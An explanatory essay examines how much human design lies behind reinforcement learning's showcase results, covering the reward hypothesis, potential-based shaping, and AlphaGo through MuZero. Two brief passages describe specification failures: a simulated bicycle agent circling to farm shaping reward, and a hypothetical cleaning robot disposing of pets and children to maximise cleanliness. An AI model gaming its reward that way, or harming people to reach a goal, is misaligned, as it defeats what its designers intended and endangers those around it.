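# How much human design lies behind reinforcement learning's showcase successes

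## What the successes are said to prove, and what counts as human design

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by a single number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Researchers have used it to build programs that beat professional players at Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2, play Atari games from the screen image, find diamonds in Minecraft and control robots. More recently, companies have used it to help train language models to solve hard problems in mathematics and programming. Engineers gave each of these systems a good deal besides a reward, although people often cite the results as proof that complex behaviour can come from reward alone. How much that help mattered varies a lot from case to case.

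All of the systems run on the same loop. At each step the learner, usually called the agent, receives an observation, such as the pixels on a screen, and picks an action, such as a joystick move. The environment responds with a new observation and a reward. The rule that maps observations to actions is called the policy. It is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Training aims to increase reward over time, measured as a sum over a fixed number of steps, a discounted sum in which later rewards count for less, or an average per step.

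Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, define the learner as only the part that makes decisions. Its body, its sensors, the actions open to it and the reward signal all belong to the environment. Under this definition, a programmer who decides that a game-playing system will receive a list of units instead of raw pixels is designing the environment, even if it feels like designing the player.

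### Three claims that often run together

The oldest of the three is the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004. Under this hypothesis, whatever people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal. The claim is about what a reward can express, not about learning.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the exact conditions under which it is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles between histories. Four of their conditions are the standard axioms of rational choice from von Neumann and Morgenstern:

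- Completeness: the preferences rank any two prospects, even if only as equally good.
- Transitivity: they never run in a circle.
- Independence: adding the same chance of the same third outcome to both sides of a comparison does not flip it.
- Continuity: between a better and a worse outcome there is always some gamble exactly as good as a given outcome in the middle.

These four axioms yield a number $u(h)$ for each whole history $h$. A fifth is needed to split that number into rewards that depend only on the latest step. It requires that adding the same first step $t$ to the front of two histories can only multiply the difference in their values by a factor $\gamma(t)$ that depends on that step. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some reward $r$ reproduces them through the rule $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)u(h)$.

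Some goals do not satisfy the axioms. A person may find justice and mercy incomparable rather than equally good, which violates completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has ruled out goals whose parts are incomparable or lack a common scale. A goal like winning at Go does not have this problem. Where the axioms hold, they guarantee that a suitable reward exists, but a learner may still be unable to make progress with it.

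The reward-is-enough hypothesis of Silver and colleagues is that intelligence and its associated abilities (perception, language, social skill and so on) all serve the maximisation of reward, and can arise as by-products of pursuing one simple reward in a rich enough environment. They warn in a footnote against confusing this with the reward hypothesis. A squirrel that minimises hunger, for example, has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and bluff about the location when other squirrels are watching. Silver and colleagues exclude the case where a designer writes a separate reward for each behaviour, such as rewarding the learner whenever it identifies an object correctly, because almost any behaviour can be produced that way. The hypothesis is interesting only if abilities arise without being individually rewarded, so the more a team rewarded its learner for particular sub-skills,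 the less its success bears on the hypothesis.

Sutton, one of the four authors, made a further distinction in a 2021 AIhub interview, *What is AI?*: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." On that reading, the hypothesis specifies what a mind has to achieve and leaves open how to build one. Course slides from McGill University call the paper a thought experiment, which seems fair. But the paper also offers a conjecture about how to build one, that powerful RL agents placed in complex environments will in practice develop sophisticated intelligence.

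The third claim, which most people have in mind when they bring up Go, is that existing systems already show this happening. Silver and colleagues make the claim modestly. They cite AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, whose reward is zero until the last move and then +1 or −1, and write that "maximising wins proved to be enough, in a simple environment such as Go". They also cite agents that learned Atari games from the score and robot arms that learned to grasp objects from a reward for successful grips. They acknowledge that these examples are far narrower than the environments animals face, and describe them as "some practical evidence". They offer no guarantee about sample efficiency (how much experience the learner needs). They say the speed and extent of learning will depend on the environment, the algorithm and its inductive biases (the assumptions its structure builds in), and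 that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

Those are large concessions for anyone who wants to use the systems as proof. The authors say learning depends on the algorithm and its biases, among other things, and people design both. People also designed the environment in every showcase result that ran in a game or a simulator.

### Who picks the environment

Several critics challenged this point. Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), compares reward to natural selection. Selection favours some variants over others but does not create them, so a mouse thrown into a cave will not learn to fly and navigate by sonar. Genes supply the variants in evolution, and he argues that program designers supply the actions among which reward selects in AI. DeepMind's researchers had described AlphaZero as learning tabula rasa, without human knowledge of the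 particular game. In reply, Roitblat lists what they built in: the rules, a board position as input, a probability for every move as output, play against itself and a tree search.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, discusses the original paper's example of a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. The robot might earn the most reward by getting rid of the utensils, the pets and the children. To prevent that, a person has to add constraints, and more of them for every new pet or toddler. He also points out that trial and error will not lead a self-driving car to invent a lidar sensor, since engineers decide most of the input it receives. He cites economic simulations in which traders with no intelligence produce realistic market behaviour because of the market's rules.

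The robot example does little damage to the idea that abilities arise from reward, because a machine that cleared a house of its inhabitants would need perception, planning and a fair amount of social intelligence. It does show how easily a simple reward can differ from what people want. The sensor and the traders are stronger examples. Both critics' arguments imply that whoever picks the environment picks the abilities, though neither quite says so. The original paper lends this some support, since Silver and colleagues write that if an environment needs social intelligence, reward maximisation will produce it. Presumably, then, an environment that does not need it gives the learner no reason to acquire it.

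Silver and colleagues had anticipated the question. Under the heading "Which environment?" they grant that the friends, teachers, tools and libraries an agent meets will shape its abilities. But they argue that whether some form of intelligence emerges does not depend on these details, since human brains become sophisticated in any culture. Under "Which reward signal?" they argue that the choice of reward hardly matters either. Their example is an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do this well, it would have to find beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help, and eventually quarry stone or start a company to collect pebbles.

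This answers the general worry better than the particular one. Collecting pebbles requires all that knowledge because the real world contains tides and people, which a Go board does not. The paper's robustness argument depends on environments about as rich as nature, and none of the systems it cites was trained in one. The human brain that thrives in any culture also starts with whatever evolution put there. The paper accepts that artificial agents may need innate knowledge too, and that knowledge would have to come from design.

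Two other criticisms concern the use of a single number as the reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues that intelligence has to weigh conflicting objectives, that one scalar may not handle this adequately, and that a powerful system maximising one number would be dangerous even if it could. Silver and colleagues hold that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, which is true, but somebody has to choose the weights. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) calls the reward-based definition of intelligence simple and useful in reinforcement learning, but repeats the complaint that rewards are hard to define precisely in practice. It adds that switching to an internal reward, such as minimising surprise, makes the definition hard to test.

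### Eight kinds of human contribution

Apart from the computing power, what people put into an RL system falls into roughly eight kinds.

1. The reward itself: what counts as success, and how much each success is worth.
2. Shaping: extra reward for intermediate progress, such as getting closer to a target.
3. Curricula and opponents: the order of tasks and starting positions, and whom the learner plays against. In self-play the opponents are copies or earlier versions of the learner, but someone still decides which versions meet.
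4. Demonstrations: recorded human behaviour that the learner imitates before or during RL.
5. Pretraining data: a large body of human text or video on which the network trains before any reward comes into play.
6. The environment and its interface: the simulator or game, what the learner observes, which actions it has, when an attempt restarts.
7. The structure of the algorithm: the type of network, any search or memory, the learning rule.
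8. Tuning: the learning rate, the discount and dozens of other settings, which people adjust after watching earlier runs fail. This is the hardest to see from outside, because a published paper may give the final values and say little about the search for them.

Human design can help with one task or with many. A bonus for building a particular structure in one game is useless anywhere else. A general learning rule that works unchanged on fifty games does little to weaken the claim that the reward produced the skill, since everyone agrees that a learner needs some learning rule. A rough test of generality is whether the component would help on a task its designers had never seen.

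Many cases fall in between. DeepMind applied one algorithm to Go, chess and shogi, which suggests that it is general, but Roitblat replies in TechTalks that it suits only games that can be posed as a tree search from a board position, and he doubts it could learn Monopoly. Pretraining data is also hard to classify. It is general by the rough test because it helps with a very wide range of tasks, but it can carry a great deal of human knowledge and may include worked examples of the very ability that the system later displays.

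### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

The theory of shaping grew out of some failures. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle rider, rewarding it for riding towards a goal but not penalising it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

Klassen (2016) gives a numerical example of the problem in the course slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. An agent loses 1 point for every step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. With a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1. The agent can then gain a point per round trip by going back and forth forever, so the goal is no longer worth reaching.

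The slides explain a remedy from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Assign each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which expresses how promising that state is. When the learner moves from $s$ to $s'$, add to the ordinary reward

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In the bicycle example, with no discounting ($\gamma = 1$) and a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward, going forward still earns a bonus of 3, but going back now costs an extra 3. The round trip comes to −2, exactly what it cost before anyone added a bonus.

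The discounted bonuses along any path from $s_0$ to an end state $s_T$ add up to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the end state has potential zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the learner started. Every policy's total from that start therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. Klassen's slides show this through the values of individual actions. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so whichever action was best remains best.

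The proviso about end states is easy to overlook. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each transition subtracts the potential added by the one before it, but no transition follows the last one to subtract what it added. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that when the system learns its potential from data, designers have to explicitly set the potential to zero at end states, and that when several agents learn at once, the guarantee becomes one about equilibria between them. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that, without more knowledge of the task, any change to the reward other than rescaling it or adding a potential-based term can change the best policy.

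Potential-based shaping still involves human help. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial estimates of each action's value include the potentials. The designer is in effect supplying a guess about the solution. If the potential equals the true long-run value of each state, the learner has very little left to learn. In practice potentials are cruder and the gains can be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared them with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal benefit in learning speed, although the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to rescaling.

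### Twenty choices

A toy problem shows how large these effects can get. A learner moves through a corridor with 20 forks, turning left or right at each, and only one sequence of turns is correct. After the last turn, it receives a reward of 1 if every turn was correct and 0 otherwise, with no feedback before then. This reward is as sparse as possible, and it specifies the goal exactly.

Random turning succeeds with probability $1/2^{20}$, or once in 1,048,576 tries. After a million random tries there is still a chance of nearly 40% that the learner has never seen a reward. Until it does, every attempt looks equally bad, and the learner has no reason to prefer any turn to any other. (Keeping a list of failed sequences would only halve the average wait.)

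Adding potential-based shaping cuts the million tries to at most three. The potential equals the number of correct turns so far and is zero at the exit, so the learner gets a bonus of 1 after each correct turn and loses the accumulated bonuses at the end. A single attempt, however bad, reveals the right direction at the first 19 forks, and the last fork takes one or two more attempts. To set this up, the designer had to be able to recognise a correct turn at 19 of the 20 forks, and so more or less had the answer already.

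One demonstration helps even more, since a learner that copies it perfectly succeeds on the first try. Copying is rarely perfect, but a learner that reproduces each turn with 90% reliability still gets all 20 right about 12% of the time, or one try in eight, which is often enough for it to learn the rest from reward. Even a weak inclination helps a lot. If pretraining on related material leads the learner to get each turn right 70% of the time, the odds of getting all 20 right improve from one in a million to about one in 1,250.

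The curriculum starts next to the goal. The learner begins at the twentieth fork, with the first 19 turns already made correctly, and needs one or two tries. It then starts at the nineteenth fork, where it again has only one unknown turn to settle, and so on back to the entrance. The whole course takes 30 tries on average and never more than 40. Nobody told the learner any of the correct turns, but the designer controlled where attempts began. That is easy in a simulator that can save and reload its state, and may be very hard with a physical robot. Someone also had to find a position near the goal to start from.

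These counts understate how many tries the methods would need, because they assume a learner that remembers everything after one trial, and neural networks learn in small, noisy steps. The figure of a million, however, overstates the difficulty, because many real tasks have more than one solution. If a thousand of the million paths led to the exit, blind search would succeed about once in a thousand tries. How often random behaviour succeeds depends on the environment, and so partly on whoever built it.

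### How to measure a contribution

Knowing that a team used demonstrations or shaping is not enough to determine how much those methods mattered. Four kinds of evidence, of varying quality, can help.

The most common test is the ablation, which removes one component from a finished system and measures how far performance falls. It can understate a component's importance when another component can do the same job. If the learner in the corridor has both a demonstration and shaping, it needs at most three tries after the demonstration is removed, and one after the shaping is removed. Each looks dispensable, but with both removed the learner needs a million tries again. An ablation can also overstate a component's importance, because engineers tuned the remaining parts to work with the one that was removed. A fair test would let them tune those parts again.

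Sometimes a laboratory publishes a later version of a system without one of its components, such as the human examples. This is strong evidence that the component was unnecessary, stronger than most ablations provide, because the designers could adapt the rest of the system to work without it. But it does little to show how much the component contributed to the earlier version, because new versions usually also have a better network and more computing power. A task that once required demonstrations may be feasible without them a few years later, with many times the computing power.

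Matched systems are two separate efforts at the same task, one with the component in question and one without. They rarely match well. The two may differ in what counts as success, which actions the learner can take and how much experience it gets, and any of these differences can matter more than the component.

Controlled training runs come closest to a proper experiment. Researchers train several learners from scratch with the same code and budget and vary a single factor, such as the data used to train a language model before reinforcement learning. But a single run can cost millions of dollars at the scale of the best-known systems, so researchers mostly do these experiments on small models and then have to argue that the results carry over to large ones.

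## Go: from human game records to self-play

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a typical game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess, so a program cannot get far by examining every continuation. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a professional player in October 2015, a year when many researchers thought such a victory was at least ten years away. Over the next four years, DeepMind published successors that started with less and less human help. It usually reported how strong each one was, which makes Go a good case for working out how much that help contributed to their strength.

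### AlphaGo: imitation first, then reward

DeepMind trained AlphaGo in stages, as Silver, Huang and colleagues explain in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016). The first stage, which involved no reward, trained a policy network, which takes a board position and gives a probability for every legal move. The network learned to predict what strong amateurs had played in about 30 million positions from 160,000 online games. After three weeks of training on 50 GPUs (graphics chips), it picked the human's move 57% of the time in positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best result from other groups.

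In the next stage, reinforcement learning, DeepMind copied the network and had the copy play about 1.3 million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero until the end of the game. After each game, training made the winner's moves slightly more likely and the loser's slightly less likely. After one day of this training, the network won more than 80% of its games against the human-trained network it had started from. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, compared with 11% for an earlier network that had learned only from human moves. It did this without looking ahead, while Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move.

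In a day of training on win-or-loss reward, the network learned a great deal that it had not learned from imitation. But it was already a decent player when that day began, much like the learner in the corridor after some pretraining.

A second network, the value network, estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind first trained it on human games, but the network memorised their results, with an average squared error of 0.19 on games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million games by self-play and trained the network on a single position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training games and 0.234 on new ones. Self-play was useful here simply because it could produce far more games than people had recorded.

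AlphaGo used both networks inside a Monte Carlo tree search, a method that builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. Each simulation follows a path down the tree, favouring moves that have led to good results so far and moves that the policy network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, it evaluates that position and uses the result to update every move along the path. After many thousands of simulations, the program plays the move that the search has visited most.

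AlphaGo evaluated each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, in which the game is played quickly to the end to see who wins. The policy network took 3 milliseconds per move, far too slow for rollouts, so the team built a rollout policy that took 2 microseconds. It matched small patterns of stones, such as the 3 by 3 area around a candidate move, and used a few handcrafted features that encode common-sense rules of Go. DeepMind set the weights on these patterns using another 8 million positions from human games.

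The networks also received Go knowledge through their input, which had 48 layers, each a 19 by 19 grid of numbers. Only a few layers showed where the stones were. Others gave the number of liberties of each group of stones (the empty points next to it, without which it dies), or how many stones a move would capture. Two showed whether a move would succeed in a ladder, a zigzag chase that can run across the whole board. To measure how much these layers helped, the team gave otherwise identical policy networks fewer of them and played each, inside AlphaGo's search, against the match version. A network given little more than the stones' positions won 15% of games. Adding how recently each stone was played raised this to 34%, and adding liberties raised it to 40%.

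Although the human-trained policy network lost more than 80% of its games against the RL network, AlphaGo played better with the human-trained network guiding its search. Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Variety helps a search because it needs several candidates to compare. The value network, however, worked better when trained on the RL network's games than on the human-trained network's games. In the finished program, human games therefore largely determined which moves AlphaGo considered, while reinforcement learning had more influence on how it judged the resulting positions.

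The team also removed whole components and measured the effect in Elo points. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often each will win, so a player with a 230-point lead should win about 79% of games.

| Version of AlphaGo (single machine) | Elo |
|---|---|
| Complete | 2,890 |
| No value network | 2,416 |
| No rollouts | 2,177 |
| No policy network | 2,077 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |

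The human-trained policy network added the most, about 800 points. That figure may be too low, because without the network the search used a simpler policy that also relied on hand-made patterns. The table therefore has no row for AlphaGo without human Go knowledge. No version without search scored higher than the best existing commercial program, which was rated 1,929.

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, although he won two of five faster, informal games. In March 2016, a larger version, now known as AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

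### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, used no human games, no rollouts and no hand-made features. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the policy and value networks with a single network that started from random weights and output both a list of move probabilities $p$ and an estimate $v$ of the result. It learned by repeating the following steps.

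1. In each position $s$, the program runs 1,600 simulations of tree search. At every step down the tree, a simulation chooses the move $a$ with the highest value of $Q(s,a) + U(s,a)$. $Q$ is the average evaluation of the positions that the search has reached through that move. $U$ is a bonus for moves that the network recommends but the search has not tried much:

$$U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

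Here $P(s,a)$ is the probability the network gave the move, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ controls how much the search explores.

2. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates $Q$ and $N$ for the moves that led there.

3. The search turns its visit counts into a new list of probabilities, $\pi_a \propto N(s,a)^{1/\tau}$, where a lower $\tau$ puts more weight on the most visited moves. The program draws its move from this list.

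4. When the game ends, the program labels every position in it with the result $z$, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.

5. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term of the loss trains the network to predict the game's actual result. The second trains it to match the move probabilities the search produced. The third keeps the weights small, which helps prevent memorisation.

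The scheme depends on the search choosing much better moves than the network does on its own. Training the network to copy the search makes the network stronger, which makes the next search stronger, and so on. DeepMind used a new version of the network to generate games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the current one.

AlphaGo Zero therefore also learned its moves by imitation, but from a search algorithm instead of the human players AlphaGo had copied. The reward affected the move probabilities only indirectly, by training the value estimates that the search relied on. This is very efficient because a game ends in a single win or loss, while the search supplies target probabilities for 362 possible moves (361 points and a pass) at every turn. The search needs a perfect simulator of Go to try moves without playing them. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against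 itself in three days. At 150 moves per game, that is roughly 735 million real moves and more than a trillion simulations.

Self-play in Go also avoids the problem that a sparse reward caused in the corridor. When a program plays itself, one side wins every game, so even a random player sees as many wins as losses from the start. To make sure that random games ended and had a winner, DeepMind stopped games after 722 moves and scored them by the Tromp-Taylor rules, because human scoring is not well defined when play stops before the players have settled their borders.

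### Did human games help or hurt?

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, running on four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) while AlphaGo Lee used 48. These results don't by themselves show that human knowledge had been holding the older program back.

The two programs differed in other ways, however, and the paper includes an experiment on one of them. The team trained four networks on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's games. Some used the older design from AlphaGo Lee and others a residual design, borrowed from image recognition, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. Some kept the policy and value networks separate and others combined them. The residual design improved play by over 600 Elo points, and combining the networks added around another 600. By the usual Elo formula, a player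 who is 1,200 points ahead loses about one game in a thousand. A better network could therefore account for a score like 100–0 by itself. (Since all four learned from AlphaGo Zero's games, though, the experiment doesn't tell us how far the older design would have got starting from scratch.)

A fairer comparison used a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, trained to predict human moves from the same online server. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, getting 54.3% right against 49.0% for the self-taught network. But the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was also better at predicting the winners of professional games, although their table shows a lower error for the self-taught network, 0.177 against 0.207.

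This comparison shows that self-play beats pure imitation, but not whether imitation is a good start for self-play, which is how the original AlphaGo used it. AlphaGo Master is more informative on that point because DeepMind gave it the same network design, learning algorithm and type of search as AlphaGo Zero, but started it from human moves and kept the handcrafted features and rollouts. Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. DeepMind then trained a second AlphaGo Zero, with a network twice as deep, for 40 days and 29 million games. It reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with Master's 4,858, and won their match 89–11.

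Human games were therefore unnecessary for superhuman Go, at least with this algorithm and this much computing power. The evidence that training on them weakens play is less strong. Master had three kinds of human input that AlphaGo Zero lacked, and we can't tell from the match which of them, if any, made it weaker.

Search mattered much more. Without looking ahead, the 40-day network had a rating of 3,055 when it played the move it rated most probable. That is slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which was rated 3,144, and more than 2,100 points below the same network with search. Even 3,055 overstates what the network could have learned without search, since search had produced all its training targets for moves.

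### What the Methods section lists

The abstract of the AlphaGo Zero paper describes an algorithm with no domain knowledge beyond the rules of the game. In the Methods section, the team is more exact and lists everything that someone would have to replace in order to apply the program to a different game:

1. Perfect knowledge of the rules, which the search uses to work out the position after each sequence of moves and to score finished games. The program also receives the list of legal moves.
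2. Tromp-Taylor scoring during training and search.
3. Input in the form of a 19 by 19 image, so that the structure of the network matches the structure of the board.
4. The symmetries of Go. Rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value, so each position gave eight training examples, and the search evaluated positions in a random orientation. The program also always saw the board from the point of view of the player to move.

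This is a short list for a program of that strength. The team even left out a rule that all earlier programs had used, which forbids players from filling in their own eyes (the enclosed points that keep a group alive).

The list doesn't include tuning. DeepMind took the network design from image recognition, where researchers had spent years developing it, and chose the training settings to match. It set the search parameters with an automatic optimiser, using a network from a preliminary run, and did so again before the 40-day run. The claim that training went on "without human intervention" is presumably true of each run, but people had used earlier runs to set up later ones.

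AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later favored variations that nobody had known. It was slow to learn ladders, which human beginners learn early and which AlphaGo's designers had encoded in two of its input layers. Ladders are difficult for a network that processes small areas of the board at a time, so without those inputs the program needed more training to learn them.

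### AlphaZero: the same program for chess and shogi

AlphaZero tested how much of AlphaGo Zero's design was specific to Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied one algorithm to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), training a separate network for each. They stopped using board symmetries, because pawns only move forward and castling differs between the two sides of the board. They also allowed for draws and generated games with the latest network, without first testing it against the previous best.

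An optimiser chose AlphaGo Zero's search settings, and AlphaZero reused them for chess, shogi and Go. The main exception was the random noise that makes the program try unusual moves. DeepMind scaled this noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, a fuller 2018 account by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, adds the schedule of learning rates as another exception.

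The program still needed the rules of each game for its search, and someone had to turn those rules into inputs and outputs. In chess, the input had 119 layers. These included the last eight positions, which castling moves remained legal, and two counts that can lead to a draw, namely how often the position had occurred and how many moves had passed without progress. The output had a separate layer for each way of moving a piece, such as three squares diagonally. When the team tried a plain list of all possible moves instead, the final strength was almost the same, though training was slightly slower.

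Ordinary chess programs relied much more on human chess knowledge than AlphaZero did. Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, evaluated positions with handcrafted measures of things like king safety and pawn structure, and many of its search shortcuts also drew on chess knowledge. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. It also won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the computer shogi champion.

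AlphaZero's results in Go give some idea of the effect of dropping the symmetries. In the 2017 tests it won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. It had played 21 million training games with 800 simulations per move, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games with 1,600 simulations per move. If the games were about equally long, that is roughly twice as much search. Each training step also used twice as many positions. The reported training time ranges from 34 hours in the 2017 paper to 13 days in the 2018 one, in both cases with 5,000 TPUs generating games. In the later test AlphaZero won 61% of games, and Silver and colleagues conclude that a general method can match one that used the symmetries to get eight times as much data. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game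 player can be both general and strong.

### What Go-specific help saves

Most researchers don't have access to thousands of TPUs, so others had a reason to put some knowledge of Go back into their programs. David Wu, of the trading firm Jane Street, did this in his program KataGo, which still learns only from self-play with tree search, as AlphaZero does. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo needed about a fiftieth of the computation of comparable methods. After 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, it overtook the final version of ELF OpenGo, a replication of AlphaZero's method that had used thousands of GPUs for two weeks.

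*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a study of opponents trained to beat KataGo, puts KataGo's training compute at 513 GPU-days. Two thousand GPUs running for 14 days would be 28,000 GPU-days, about 55 times as much, so the two accounts are consistent.

Some of the saving came from giving the network more to predict. Besides the next move and the winner, KataGo's network learns to predict the opponent's reply and which player will own each point of the board. The program doesn't use these extra predictions to choose its moves. They only speed up training, presumably because a map of who won each part of the board carries much more information than a single win or loss. To choose ownership as something to predict, a person had to know that it decides a game of Go.

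The factor of 50 is an upper limit on how much knowledge of Go reduced the computation needed for training. Wu attributes much of the gain to general improvements that might also help with other problems, and says that techniques specific to Go gave a further gain. These gains multiply, so if the general improvements had cut the computation by a factor of ten, the Go-specific ones would account for another factor of five. That would be a large saving, but small compared with what shaping saved in the corridor. In Go, search and self-play already provided a useful signal, so knowledge of the game mostly saved time.

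### MuZero: learning the rules well enough to plan

AlphaZero still relied on a perfect simulator. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) explain in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that AlphaZero's search used the rules to find the position after a move, to find which moves were legal there, and to recognise when the game was over. Their program, MuZero, uses a learned model for all three.

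The model has three parts, which DeepMind trained together. The first turns recent observations, such as the board, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third takes a hidden state and gives move probabilities and an estimate of the result, the same outputs as AlphaZero's network. The search then runs entirely on hidden states. In training, the model starts from a position in a recorded game and follows the next five moves the program played. All three parts are adjusted so that the predictions match the search probabilities, the results and the rewards at each step. The hidden state only has to contain whatever helps with those predictions, so it need not resemble a board.

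Schrittwieser and colleagues say that MuZero has no knowledge of the game rules. That is true of what happens inside its search, but it does receive some information from the rules:

- It sees the board in much the same encoded form as AlphaZero. In chess, the team extended the record from the last 8 positions to the last 100, so that the program could predict draws.
- It gets the list of legal moves in the actual position, and it rules out illegal ones for its next move. It gets no such list for the positions it imagines.
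- The real game carries out its moves, decides when play is over and reports a win, draw or loss as the reward.
- The designers also told it that in board games no reward arrives before the end and later rewards count in full.

These concessions seem modest, since a human beginner playing on a website that rejects illegal moves and announces the winner would be in a similar position.

Removing the simulator hurt performance surprisingly little. In Go, MuZero slightly outperformed AlphaZero with a somewhat smaller network. It still matched AlphaZero, which used the real rules, when the team let it search for ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. The same algorithm set a new record across 57 Atari video games, beating the previous best program on 42 of them. The team did adjust some settings for Atari, for instance running 50 simulations per move instead of the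 800 used in board games, and discounting later rewards.

### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, had objected to the words "tabula rasa" before MuZero appeared. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) describes the abilities of any mind or machine as a function $f(a, r, k, e)$ of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have no $r$ or $k$ and almost no $a$. He argues that AlphaGo and its successors had plenty of all three built-in components. DeepMind's programmers had built in tree search, the rules, the layout of the board, the symmetries, and convolution, a network structure that detects the same pattern wherever it appears on the board. In his view, the programs illustrate "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

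This accurately describes the programs he was discussing and broadly matches the list in DeepMind's own Methods section. But he was only partly right about which items were essential.

His argument about the symmetries is his least convincing. He points out that DeepMind used them for Go but not for chess, and takes this as a sign of human knowledge. But AlphaZero didn't use them for Go either, and it still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

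Marcus wrote that these programs could not learn the rules of a new game and relied on programmers to put them in. MuZero later undercut much of that argument. He also predicted that DeepMind would probably need a broader set of built-in machinery to handle board games and Atari together than either kind of system had used alone. MuZero handled both, but his prediction was only half right. MuZero had more machinery than DQN, DeepMind's original Atari program, which had no tree search and no model of the game, but its search contained less built-in knowledge of board games than AlphaZero's.

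Marcus also suspected that DeepMind had tried its Atari program on Go, that it had failed, and that nobody had reported the failure. His only evidence is that the experiment would have been easy. Still, it is reasonable to guess that such a program would have played poorly, since Schrittwieser and colleagues write that methods which learn without a model of the game are far from the state of the art in chess and Go. His wider complaint, that researchers publish the designs that work and not the others, applies to every program here, because the unpublished designs are part of the human trial and error that came before the machine's.

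His strongest point is about search. Every program from AlphaGo to MuZero had it, no program learned it, and removing it from the finished AlphaGo Zero cost more than 2,100 Elo points. It even helped where Marcus thought it had little value. On the Atari game Ms. Pacman, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's search-based training with a standard method that uses no search, keeping the size of the network and the amount of training the same. The program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. (Searching at the moment of play matters less on Atari. A fully trained MuZero did well there even when it just followed its policy network.)

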